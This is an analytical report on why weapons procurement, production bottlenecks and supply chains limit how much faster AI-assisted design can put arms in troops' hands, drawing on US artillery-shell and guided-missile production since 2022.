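# Weapons production and procurement lead times as a limit on military advantage from AI

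## From idea to arsenal: the steps, how long they take and what AI can speed up

Weapons procurement is the process in which a government decides what its armed forces need, pays firms to develop and build it, and delivers it to troops. In the United States, a major new weapon usually takes more than a decade from the formal start of its program to when a first unit can use it. Part of that time goes into design, analysis and planning, which AI systems increasingly do on their own. The rest goes into building, testing, and waiting for parts, approvals and money. A country that leads in AI may therefore design new weapons far faster than its rivals and still not have them. If AI made design and planning almost instant, how much sooner would weapons reach troops in useful numbers?

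How quickly a country can build an arsenal depends on lead time and production rate, which people often confuse. Lead time is the delay between ordering something and receiving it. The production rate is how many finished items arrive per month or year after that. A country with a short lead time but a very low production rate gets a few weapons early, but it takes a long time to get many.

### The steps

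The table lists the steps the Pentagon (the US defense department, called the Department of War in its 2026 documents) follows to take a weapon from idea to use. Most steps mix several kinds of time, so the third column is a judgment about which kind usually dominates.

| Step | What happens | Where the time mostly goes | What current AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A military service writes down what the weapon must do | Thinking and paperwork | Draft documents, compare options, run simulated battles |
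| Budget | The Pentagon requests money and Congress votes on it | Waiting | Prepare cost estimates; it has no vote |
| Design | Engineers produce drawings, computer models and software | Thinking | A great deal: drawings, circuit boards, simulation, code |
| Prototype | A firm builds the first working examples | Physical work | Plan the build, write instructions for machines |
| Testing | Crews fly, fire and break the prototypes | Physical work, waiting for test ranges | Pick the most informative tests, analyze results quickly |
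| Qualification | Officials approve each part, process and supplier for use in the weapon | Paperwork that rests on physical tests | Assemble and check the evidence |
| Contract | The Pentagon and the firm agree on price and terms | Paperwork | Draft and review terms |
| Tooling | Toolmakers make or adapt the dies, molds, fixtures, machine tools and test equipment for this one product | Physical work, waiting | Design fixtures, program machine tools |
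| First production | Workers build the first items that pass inspection | Physical work | Write work instructions, spot defects in images |
| Ramp-up | The factory climbs from its first acceptable item to its planned production rate | Physical work, hiring, waiting for suppliers | Schedule work, predict shortages |
| Delivery | The weapon travels to the unit, or into orbit | Waiting for transport | Plan routes and loads |
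| Training | Crews and mechanics learn to use and repair it | Practice | Tutor, run simulators |

The last column is based on what AI could do in late 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (November 2026) describes models that help engineers prepare drawings, design circuit boards and run simulations. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one area. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more impressed. He judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" a match for most human experts at most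 intellectual work on a computer, a standard that excludes physical work. On mechanical design, Yadav (2026) wrote in *How AI-Driven Design Tools Are Missing the Mechanical Reality of Robotics* that AI excels at generating designs, but that motion, variation between parts and manufacturing keep exposing its limits.

None of these results measures how much AI speeds up weapon design. The worked example below assumes a tenfold speed-up of the whole design phase, which is probably generous because a drawing that an agent finishes in an hour may still wait three weeks for a signature.

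### The baseline: over 12 years

The best public measure of how long the whole sequence takes is the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. It covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, together worth more than $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are major programs, 23 are on a faster route and six have yet to start formally. For the major programs, the average time to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years.

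GAO counts the months from program start to "initial operational capability", when some units have received the weapon in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. The 43 major programs that have reached this point took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 have not reached it and expect to take an average of 149 months, or 12.4 years. The headline figure matches this second group (pooling all 60 programs gives about 11.4 years), so it is mostly a forecast. It is probably also too low, because the average leaves out six programs that have no new delivery date, most of them because long delays forced them to redo their schedules. Eight others postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without changing their final date. GAO expects the average to keep rising.

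The measure also leaves out steps at both ends of the table. Program start generally coincides with the start of full development, after a service has already spent some time on its requirement. The count stops when the first units are equipped, which may be a single battery or squadron, before there is a useful arsenal.

Where do the years go? GAO gives many examples, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* collects some of the more telling ones:

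- Testing: the Air Force cut the flight tests of a hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five and still had "effectively zero margin" in the schedule. One serious failure would probably leave the five unfinished within the allotted time.
- Qualification: by October 2025 the Air Force had approved seven of about 80 certification plans for the next presidential aircraft.
- First production: the Army's second battery of long-range hypersonic missiles slipped by at least six months, partly because the work standards for building the missile were missing, inconsistent or unclear.
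- Ramp-up: the first 13 follow-on ships of the newest destroyer type are 55 months behind schedule, up from 41 a year earlier. The causes are hiring at current wages, suppliers and frequent design changes.
- Delivery: a missile-warning satellite was complete in January 2026, but could launch no earlier than October because the launch schedule was crowded.

AI could plausibly have helped to write clear work standards, which is a language task, and to improve the design work up front, which should mean fewer changes on the slipway. It probably could have done little about the launch queue or the wages.

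Faster thinking may also help by stopping the Pentagon from building the wrong thing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) argues that the budget process requires long-term funding for a weapon before the Pentagon knows what the military needs. Programs then "fail slow". The Army has spent eight years and three acquisition efforts on an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. Industry produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, so manufacturing was not the obstacle, but the headsets did not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage. Leading commercial firms avoid this by revising the product and the business case as they learn from users, and by investing more only as the product proves successful. AI could make each revision cheaper, provided the budget rules let a program change course.

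### The five-year route

The Pentagon already has an alternative to the 12-year process for weapons that a program can prototype or field within five years. This route, called the "middle tier of acquisition", exempts programs from some of the usual steps, and the Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 large programs now using it.

Whether a program finishes within the five years seems to depend heavily on how mature its technology is at the start. Engineers grade a technology's readiness on a nine-level scale, and GAO counts it as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in a realistic setting. For satellites, level 6 is enough because testing in space is difficult. Of the 40 programs that entered the route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology, some of it at level 3 or 4. Advancing a single level can take several years, and it gets harder near the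 top of the scale. A program that starts at level 4 may need most of its five years, or more, before it has anything worth fielding.

The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber started on the five-year route, then moved to the ordinary one. Its current plan allows another seven years to reach an initial capability, which would make 14 in total. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered the five-year route with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of a jet that first flew in the 1970s, so its modest aims may explain its success as much as the route does.

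Programs entered unready because Pentagon policy does not require mature technology at entry, even though it describes the route as unsuitable for programs that mainly develop technology. The services also have no good alternative for immature technology they badly want. Eleven programs started without identifying which technologies were critical. The Army identified those for its XM30 infantry vehicle seven years after it put the program on the route. GAO recommended that such programs start only with mature technology or develop immature technology separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

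AI can help engineers find out sooner that an idea will fail, but it cannot by itself bring a technology to level 7, because reaching that level means running a physical prototype under realistic conditions. AI would also have less data to work with than discussions of digital design suggest. Of 48 programs that GAO questioned, four had or planned a full digital twin, a computer model of the whole weapon that takes in live data from the physical one. Seven had or planned a complete "digital thread", a linked record of design and manufacturing data. Programs that struggled with these tools cited the up-front cost, data that belongs to contractors, and classified networks with no outside connection, all of which would also hinder a commercial AI agent.

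### Twenty-one days to plan

In early August 2026, after five months of war with Iran had run down American missile stocks, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave defense firms at most 21 days to submit plans for faster deliveries or higher production. "Yearslong development cycles are not acceptable," he wrote in a memo described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon presses defense firms to build weapons as Iran war depletes stocks* (2026). Firms had to offer their fastest production schedule, propose specific investments and new facilities, and show they were willing to risk their own money. The programs under consideration included a new missile-defense interceptor, a surface-to-air missile system, a mobile radar and a satellite system for tracking missiles.

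AI can help a defense firm meet a demanding deadline like the three weeks the Pentagon gave executives to submit production plans, but funding those plans takes longer. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed in Fortune's *Pentagon tells defense execs to submit plans in 3 weeks* (2026) that the plans feed into the budget for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. A firm that finished its plan in August 2026 would thus wait about 13 months for money from that budget, if Congress passes it on time. In August 2026, Congress was deadlocked over the fiscal year 2027 budget.

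The Pentagon had tried to get ahead of Congress with framework agreements, which are multiyear understandings on future purchases that still need appropriations and a contract. "They are agreements to agree," Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some firms were spending their own money in the meantime, which he called a bit of a gamble for companies that answer to shareholders. The Pentagon has turned some of the agreements into large multiyear awards. It was still keeping the 21-day plans private on September 21, according to *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Oliverio, 2026), so outsiders cannot yet judge how much time the firms thought they could save.

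### Delay: how much a faster design saves

The arithmetic of partial speed-ups is simple and rather deflating. Every project has a critical path, the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the finish date. Shortening a step outside that chain saves no time at all. Let T be the length of the critical path, f the share of it that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The untouched part still takes T × (1 − f). The accelerated part used to take T × f and now takes T × f/s. Added together:

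new time = T × [(1 − f) + f/s]

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, from the study of how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

For example, in a 12-year program with 4 years of design and planning on its critical path, f is one third. If AI does that work ten times faster, the 4 years shrink to 0.4 and the program takes 8.4 years. If AI did the work instantly, the program would still take 8 years, only about five months less.

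The split between design and the rest of the program is invented, and it affects the result more than the speed-up does. The next table varies both the split and the speed-up, again for an illustrative 12-year program.

| Design and planning on the critical path | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 years | 10.2 years | 10 years |
| 4 years | 10 years | 8.4 years | 8 years |
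| 6 years | 9 years | 6.6 years | 6 years |
| 8 years | 8 years | 4.8 years | 4 years |

Someone who believes AI will transform procurement should therefore argue that f is higher, that is, that thinking takes up far more of the 12 years than the table of steps implies. There is some truth to this. Programs repeat tests because designs fail, and they wait for reviews because reviewers have to read. But faster reviews can't shorten steps such as manufacturing, where lead times for missiles are 25 to 51 months. Modest gains on the slow steps would also save a lot of time. If AI also made the example's 3 years of testing one and a half times as fast, the program would be another year shorter, which is more than twice the time saved by making design instant rather than ten times as fast.

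The formula can overstate or understate the benefit of faster design. It assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends, but real programs overlap them. If toolmakers start work before engineers finish the drawings, speeding up design saves less time than the formula predicts. Faster design can also let a program finish its drawings before construction starts, which avoids the risk of building from an incomplete design. Construction of the Navy's Constellation frigate began before its design was complete. The design remained unstable for years, and in November 2025 the Navy cut the class from 20 ships to two. A complete design would have given the yard a stable ship to build. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the design months that AI removes.

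It fails more seriously when a new design avoids a slow step altogether. Choosing a motor already in mass production, for example, saves the years needed to develop and qualify a new one. Copying an existing weapon can also save time. The American LUCAS attack drone is a reverse-engineered Iranian Shahed-136 that costs $55,000, and US forces have already used it in combat, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*. These choices change T itself. An AI that could search thousands of designs for one that needs no scarce part and no new factory might save more time than an AI that draws the original design in an afternoon. Such substitutes usually perform worse, and a cheap drone does not do the job of a missile interceptor.

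### Rate: the narrowest stage

Once deliveries begin, a different rule applies. The output of a production chain equals the capacity of its narrowest stage, the bottleneck.

Suppose suppliers can make 60 rocket motors and 40 seekers (the sensors that guide missiles to their targets) a month, and the prime contractor, the firm that delivers the finished weapon, can assemble 100 missiles a month. The seeker supply limits output to 40 missiles. If AI scheduling doubled assembly capacity to 200, output would still be 40. Doubling the seeker supply to 80 would raise output to 60, the limit set by the motors. A stockpile of seekers can hide the shortage for a few months before it runs out. Some forecasters of AI-run industry expect the bottleneck to shift in a similar way on a larger scale, from engineers to factories and test ranges.

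A shortage of money or a late contract can also hold back output on its own, just as a slow production step can. CSIS judges that recent growth in American munitions output can continue only with adequate appropriations, further investment by firms, timely contracts and competent execution.

The number of weapons a country has on a given day depends on when deliveries began and how fast it builds, so an early start is worth less than it looks if the production rate is low. Suppose one country uses AI to begin deliveries 3.6 years before its rival, the saving in the example above, and builds 40 missiles a month while the rival builds 100. If both produce at full rate from the first day and neither fires any, the leader has about 1,730 missiles when the rival's first one arrives, and the rival catches up about two and a half years later.

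## Artillery shells for Ukraine: a new automated plant that made no usable parts

Artillery shells are a good first case because they needed almost no design work. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army already had a standard 155-millimeter shell, the M795, with finished drawings and completed tests. It was making about 14,000 shells a month and needed far more, so the Pentagon set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025. By March 2026 output had reached 36,000 a month. Because there was so little left to design, nearly all of the delay came from factories.

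The March figure comes from *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), which the Department of War Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published in July. Altman (2026) quotes it at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. The United States gave Ukraine more than 3 million shells. Together with training, testing and foreign sales, this reduced American stocks by more than 3.6 million. Replacing that many would take over 21 years at the prewar production rate, about eight years at the March 2026 rate and three years at the goal rate. Ukrainian forces were at one point firing about 8,000 shells a day, according to White (2026) in *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million*. At that pace, a year of prewar American production would have lasted them three weeks.

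### How a shell is made

The Army's plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, makes shell bodies in century-old buildings that once housed a locomotive repair shop. The steps below draw on TIME's *Inside the U.S. Army Plant Making Artillery Shells for Ukraine* and Hansen's *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts* (2020).

1. Forging: a saw cuts steel rods into short blocks called billets, which weigh 115 pounds each, as Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. Each billet spends an hour in a furnace at about 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Robot arms then move it through three stations that pierce, stretch and press it into a tube, which takes 90 seconds.
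2. Cooling: the tube travels along a conveyor for four hours. Inspectors measure it while it is hot and again when it is cold.
3. Machining and heat treatment: machines shave off about 30 pounds of metal and press one end into a nose. A furnace hardens the steel, and a final cut brings the body to within thousandths of an inch of its specified size.
4. Filling: a truck takes the bodies to another plant, where workers pour in melted explosive, usually TNT, and let it set. The finished M795 is 33 inches long and weighs 103 pounds, according to its manufacturer, American Ordnance.
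5. Fuze and propellant: the fuze sets off the explosive. The propellant that drives the shell out of the gun comes as a separate charge, which the Army buys under separate contracts. One set of orders, described in U.S. Army's *US Army awards key contracts to further enhance 155mm artillery production capacity*, covered 500,000 charges of one type and nearly 2.5 million of a newer modular type.

A shell's metal body takes about three days to make, but several months can then pass before it leaves for the filling plant. AI scheduling could plausibly shorten that wait, which would cut the lead time but not raise the production rate.

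### Where the bottleneck was

Four plants were meant to supply the metal bodies. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* gives the Inspector General's figures for each:

| Metal parts plant | Monthly output, March 2026 | Planned monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 10,000 | 15,000 |
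| Mesquite, Texas | 0 | 30,000 |
| Total | 46,000 | 101,000 |

Without Mesquite, the other three plants can make at most 71,000 shell bodies a month, even if they all meet their targets. The Army expects its filling plants to handle 140,000 a month by December 2027, so about half of that capacity would go unused. The Inspector General called metal parts "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 a month (quoted in Army Times, 2026).

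Metal parts may not have limited production in March 2026, however. The plants made 46,000 shell bodies that month, but the Army finished only 36,000 rounds. The gap could be due to the months-long wait between forging and filling, since the rounds finished in March used bodies from earlier months. Or the filling plants may have been running slowly, in which case a working Mesquite plant would mostly have added to the stock of empty shells.

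Scranton's output is perhaps more surprising than Mesquite's. In 2020 Hansen described an upgrade that had raised the capacity of Scranton's 155 mm line from 12,000 to 15,000 shells a month. By early 2023 Scranton and Wilkes-Barre had received more than $420 million for a new building, equipment and automation. Three years later, problems with upgrading its equipment had limited Scranton's output to 15,000 a month.

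Published totals for the whole program also disagree. Defense One (2025) reported 40,000 shells a month in June 2025, and Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, noted a month later that the rate had not changed for nearly a year. In February 2026 the Army's head of acquisition, Brent Ingraham, told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026). The Inspector General's figure for March was 36,000, which appears to be the latest public count. Ingraham was probably describing the plants' capacity, and the Inspector General their actual output. The Army expected the three working metal plants to reach their combined 71,000 a month by September 2026, according to Vandiver.

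### Mesquite

In the fall of 2022, General Dynamics, which runs the Scranton plant for the Army, proposed a second plant with newer technology, though it could have built one with the same kind of forging presses as Scranton's. ProPublica interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company, the Army, the Pentagon and the White House to reconstruct what happened next.

The proposal relied on machinery from the Turkish firm Repkon. This machinery adds a step called flow-forming, in which a machine spins the hot-forged steel at high speed and squeezes it into a longer, thinner tube. The same equipment could in principle make shells of several sizes. More importantly, Repkon had a production line ready to sell, and Army officials expected adapting it to be faster than obtaining new equipment for the M795.

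But Repkon had designed the line for the M107, a shell that dates from 1958, and the machines had never made an M795, which is slightly longer and heavier and uses a different steel. Repkon told the Army that customer privacy prevented it from inspecting the lines that other countries were running. The Army went ahead without requiring a demonstration that the equipment could make an acceptable M795. It told ProPublica that formal testing had to wait until all the machinery was in place. Officials later described the project to the Inspector General as "high-risk, high-reward". The Army placed the first order in November 2022, without competition, and went on to buy three lines, although General Dynamics had proposed one.

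The company was missing milestones within seven months. In April 2024 it failed to hold a scheduled "first article test", in which a factory shows that its first items meet the specification. The plant still opened on May 29, 2024, with speeches about automation and digital data capture. Three former workers told ProPublica that the shells on display had come from elsewhere.

Inside the plant, robot arms soaked in oil caught fire as they moved steel heated to 1,800 degrees. Others swung out of control and smashed into equipment. The flow-forming machine often cracked the steel, and workers hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them running. In September 2024 Doug Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, said there had been "no major delays". The company missed its November 2024 deadline for the first production line and its April 2025 deadline for the second. In August 2025 the Army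 stopped work on two of the three lines. By March 2026 the plant had not made a single part within specification.

The Inspector General put the cost at $469 million, while the Army told ProPublica it was $533 million. General Dynamics told the Inspector General that it had met or exceeded requirements, and said ProPublica's reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances".

The repair plan mostly reverses the original choice. Bloomberg's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026) reported in June that the company is spending that sum from its own money and ending its partnership with Repkon. It is replacing most of the Turkish machines with traditional ones like those at Scranton. The company expects to start production in 2027, with two lines making 20,000 bodies a month, mainly for foreign buyers. The Army wants another 9,000 a month from suppliers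 that should be ready by December 2028. With the 71,000 from the other plants, the total would be exactly 100,000 a month, more than three years late. The Inspector General objected that the Army had not explained how Mesquite would get from zero to its new target.

At least one other ammunition program has a delivery record as poor as Mesquite's. The contractor for the Army's new 120 mm tank shell delivered 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026, according to *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026).

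### Explosives and propellant

On the day Mesquite opened, John Reim, the general in charge of Army ammunition, said that metal was no longer the main problem. According to Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, Reim said that "we operate at the speed of steel" had been an office joke early in the war, but that the focus was now on explosives and propellants. Two years later the Inspector General cited metal as a problem again, probably because Reim's assessment had assumed that Mesquite would work.

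The concern about explosives was reasonable. The United States has not made TNT since 1986 and imports what it uses. In November 2024 the Army awarded a contract worth up to $435 million for a TNT plant in Graham, Kentucky. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the plant would be complete by early November 2028, but the date is now February 15, 2029, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant*. That is 51 months from contract to completion. The plant will have about 50 permanent jobs, according to ABC News, so replacing its operators with AI would save very little.

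The contract also went to the American offshoot of Repkon, a Turkish firm, again without competition. Repkon's chief executive co-founded the offshoot, which has since renamed itself Paligen Technologies and told ProPublica that it and Repkon are "wholly separate companies".

Propellant depends on nitrocellulose, which is made by treating cotton or wood fiber with nitric acid. The Army's main source is a Second World War plant in Radford, Virginia. It's unclear how many shells a month the current supply could support, but expanding it means more work with acids and explosives at old sites. *The Pentagon needs more ammo for the Iran war* (Kehrt, 2026) describes polluted waterways and repeated safety violations at the Army's aging ammunition factories. In March 2026 the Army was also planning a research and manufacturing center to raise explosives output (Peck, 2026, *US Army plans research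 center to boost explosives production*).

The filling plants have their own construction schedules. The plant in Parsons, Kansas, opened in April 2026 and will fill 12,000 shells a month at full capacity (Chambers, 2026, *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*). Another in Camden, Arkansas, should fill 50,000 a month. For the monthly total to reach 140,000, the Army's old plant in Iowa would have to fill 78,000, but its capacity in 2024 was 30,000. The Army broke ground on a replacement for Iowa's wartime production line only in July 2026 (Chambers, 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*). If the December 2027 target depends on the new complex, the Army has 17 months from groundbreaking to put up 13 buildings and start production.

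### Plants that did better

General Dynamics also built Camden, another highly automated plant, although the company had never filled this shell before. Construction began in April 2023 and the plant opened two years later. Urbaniak (2025), in *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, reported that a contracting officer who toured it found "everything was machine driven, with very few operators". So automation alone doesn't explain what happened at Mesquite. Mesquite had to automate a forming process that had never produced the shell, whereas Camden automated the filling of a standard shell.

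In Germany, the arms maker Rheinmetall broke ground on a shell plant at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025. It planned to make about 25,000 shells in the first year and 350,000 a year from 2027, or about 29,000 a month, almost the same as Mesquite's original target. Rheinmetall already made ammunition at Unterlüß and knew the product, but its plan still allowed more than a year to ramp up production after the opening.

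Russia has produced far more shells than either country. NATO intelligence estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery munitions a month, though that total covers several calibers and may include refurbished shells. Russia reached that rate largely by running existing factories around the clock. It had kept much more of its Cold War capacity than the United States, which went from 86 military ammunition plants around the time of the Korean War to five government-owned ones by 2023.

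### What AI could have changed

AI could probably have helped most before the Army bought any equipment. A simulation of the M795's steel in the Turkish machines might have predicted the cracking, if Repkon had shared enough data to build one. But officials already knew that the equipment was for a different shell and steel. They went ahead because, as a former Army official told ProPublica, "There was incredible pressure to go fast." A better warning might not have changed their minds, but a physical trial might have, because cracked shells are harder to dismiss than a prediction.

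Once the machines were in Texas, AI could have helped with process control and fault diagnosis. Software can compare furnace temperatures, press forces and measurements of each finished part, then adjust the settings before the parts drift out of tolerance. This works best on a process that already makes mostly good parts. Mesquite had no data from good parts, and data from Scranton would not have covered the flow-forming step. An AI agent might have found out why the robot arms swung loose, but five former employees said Repkon refused to share the passwords for important equipment.

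General Dynamics is now trying AI at the plant. In June 2026 General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems (2026) announced a partnership with Deterrence, a three-year-old company that promises factories that "learn, adapt, and scale in real time". One former worker responded that there was nothing to learn or adapt because "It's all broken." The announcement gives no results. Even if Mesquite makes good shells in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the AI contributed, because the company is replacing the machines at the same time.

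AI would have a better chance of raising output at the plants that already work than at Mesquite, which has supplied the Army with no shell bodies. Scranton once cut the labor needed to switch a forging press between products from 18–24 worker-hours to 2–4 by redesigning how workers change the dies. AI might find more improvements like that. If it raised output at the three working plants by 10%, the Army would get 4,600 more bodies a month.

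AI could save less time on explosives than the TNT plant's 51-month schedule suggests. Suppose that 12 of those months go to design and paperwork on the critical path, and that AI does this work ten times faster. The plant would then open about 11 months early, in spring 2028, still more than six years after the invasion. If AI found a substitute for TNT, the Army could avoid waiting for the plant, but it would have to qualify the new filling in real shells, and someone would have to make it in bulk.

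## Stinger and three other missiles: why some production lines sped up and others did not

An artillery shell is mostly steel and explosive, but a guided missile also needs a seeker, computer chips and a rocket motor. Often only one firm still makes a given part, and sometimes none does. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Pentagon tried to raise output of several guided missiles. It had plenty of money and emergency powers for all of them, but the results differed widely.

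*Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) tries to explain why some production lines sped up and others did not. Loidolt, a researcher at the US National Defense University, studied surges, which are temporary increases in weapons output that do not involve converting the civilian economy. In September 2024, the Pentagon had published a list of impressive production increases alongside the $5.3 billion it had invested, implying that the money had caused the increases. Because a press release would be expected to leave out failures, Loidolt also looked at a missile whose production had stagnated.

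The United States gave all four missiles to Ukraine, and officials or manufacturers wanted to speed up production of each. The US Army manages all four, so differences between the military services can't explain the results. For each missile, Loidolt traced the Army's purchases from 2002 to 2024, the factory's capacity on a single daily shift, and its maximum capacity with existing facilities. He cautions that the four are not a random sample and are not perfectly comparable.

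| Missile | Use | In service since about | Purchases before the invasion | Production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | Shoulder-fired, against low-flying aircraft | 1981 | No US purchase for 18 years | Stagnated |
| Javelin | Shoulder-fired, against tanks | 1996 | Just enough to keep the line open | Up 14% |
| GMLRS | Guided artillery rocket with a range of about 70 km | 2005 | Over 26,000 by the US and partners, 2017–2021 | Up 40% |
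| PAC-3 MSE | Patriot interceptor, against aircraft and missiles | 2015 | Over 1,000 by the US Army, 2015–2021 | More than doubled |

### Restarting Stinger

The United States has given Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers. Press Herald reported that, by the manufacturer Raytheon's count, Ukrainian forces used 13 years' worth of Stinger production in the first eight months of the war.

The Army ordered replacements quickly. It received extra money from Congress on May 1, 2022, and within 20 days issued an "undefinitized" order, which lets a firm start work before the two sides settle the price. By the end of the month Raytheon had a contract worth $624 million. The Pentagon expected the work to finish by the end of June 2026, according to Shephard. The 20 days of contracting were a little over 1% of the time between the funding and the planned completion.

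Most of the remaining wait was due to the state of the production line. The Army had not bought a Stinger for 18 years because its stocks were full. It was refurbishing the missiles it had and planning a successor. The Stinger line was a cold line, meaning that production had stopped, while a warm line is kept running by steady orders. Raytheon had started and stopped production seven times to fill foreign orders, but the foreign customer had supplied many of the rare, outdated parts, so those orders did little to keep suppliers ready for an American one.

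When Raytheon tried to restart production in 2022, several parts of the seeker were "no longer commercially available", and engineers had to redesign them first. This problem, known as obsolescence, often involves electronics, because commercial chips go out of production long before the weapons that contain them go out of service. A program manager who sees the problem coming can make a "lifetime buy", a purchase large enough to last as long as the weapon does, but this is expensive and doesn't work for parts with a short shelf life. The alternative is to redesign the part and qualify the new version, which takes too long to be much use in a crisis.

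Raytheon was also short of people, because workers assemble the Stinger by hand and most of those who knew how had retired. Rocket motors were scarce too. The motor supplier announced its contract for the replacement missiles in March 2024, some 22 months after the Army's order (L3Harris, *Aerojet Rocketdyne's Stinger Propulsion Contract Will Support Raytheon's*, 2024). The company had been making Stinger motors for decades, for foreign sales and for the Army's refurbishment program, so it did not have to relearn how to make them.

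Stinger production was originally estimated to be able to resume in 2023, but the date slipped, and both the Pentagon and Raytheon came to expect deliveries no earlier than mid-2026. In mid-2025 the Army was still asking Congress for money to redesign the missile's detector assembly, its custom chips and the sensor that measures its roll, according to *Stinger Mods*, HigherGov's summary of the budget request. Some of that work may have been for later orders, since the Army also wanted to remove limits on production capacity.

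It is unclear whether the missiles ordered in May 2022 arrived on time. Raytheon (2026) announced in July that it would double Stinger production with European partners, but gave no delivery figures for the American order. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, written during the war with Iran, describes the remaining American inventory as small, which suggests that any deliveries had replenished little of it by then.

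### Javelin, GMLRS and the Patriot interceptor

Javelin was still in production before the war, but it needed orders from the Army, the other services and foreign buyers combined just to reach its minimum sustaining rate, the lowest output at which a line can keep going. In May 2022 its manufacturer set out to double production, which it thought would take "a number of months, maybe even a couple years".

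Supplier and assembly problems, rather than a lack of money, held back Javelin production. The Army bought more than 2,000 Javelins that May and another 1,800 in September, and in 2023 it signed a three-year deal worth up to $7 billion. The Pentagon also spent $78 million on expanding production. But by 2024 output had risen by only 14%, and according to Army data the line's maximum possible rate fell after the invasion. The motor maker was having trouble with its own suppliers, and the missile's assemblers needed more workers, tooling and test equipment. In 2026 Lockheed Martin's *Scaling Up Javelin Supply Chain* still gave "later this year" as the date for the higher production rate, four years after the company set its goal.

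GMLRS suffered from the same shortage of rocket motors but was much better prepared. By 2021 the manufacturer had begun building up a second motor supplier. Managers had made lifetime buys of the custom chips in the guidance set, and the Army had a list of other parts that were going out of production. Output reached about 14,000 rockets a year in 2024, 40% more than before the war. (Loidolt's article gives 14,000 a month, evidently a mistake, because the United States and its partners had been buying only about 5,200 a year.) Even this program had to update its guidance set at the end of 2023 because some parts had become obsolete.

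The PAC-3 MSE had the strongest production growth, and much of the preparation for that growth also came before the invasion. Its managers kept a schedule of redesigns so that obsolete parts would not take them by surprise, and Lockheed Martin began expanding the factory in 2019. The expansion opened in late 2022, when Ukraine badly needed interceptors.

Loidolt attributes the differences to purchases and investment made before the crisis, not to the money and emergency powers that came afterward. Steady orders give suppliers a reason to stay in business, and they expose problems early enough to fix. Stinger and Javelin also received crisis money and fast contracts, but had few of these advantages.

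### How far to trust the finding

With only four cases, other explanations fit the same pattern. The one I would expect a skeptic to raise first is age.

Output rose more for newer missiles, from Stinger (1981) to the PAC-3 MSE (2015). Older missiles contain more obsolete parts, but the Army is also more likely to have stopped buying them, and four cases are too few to separate the two causes. Output of the 155 mm shell, an older product, more than doubled, but the shell has no seeker or chips that could go out of production. A better test would be an old guided missile that the Army had never stopped buying. If age matters most, the Army would have to pay for regular redesigns as well as keep its orders steady.

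Complexity does not explain the differences in growth well. The PAC-3 MSE is more advanced than Javelin and full of electronics, yet its production grew far more.

The PAC-3 MSE is also an odd example of a surge. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Lockheed Martin already planned to reach 500 interceptors a year, so much of the growth would have happened without the war. This fits Loidolt's argument that the decisive choices came early, but we can learn little from it about how a production line that is already running responds to a sudden emergency.

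The two-year window is a bigger problem. According to CSIS, munitions generally take two to four years from contract to delivery. Missiles bought with the first crisis money, in May 2022, would therefore arrive between May 2024 and May 2026. Loidolt's data end in 2024, so they can show little of the money's effect. Loidolt (2026), in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production*, accepts that the full results of the crisis spending are still to come.

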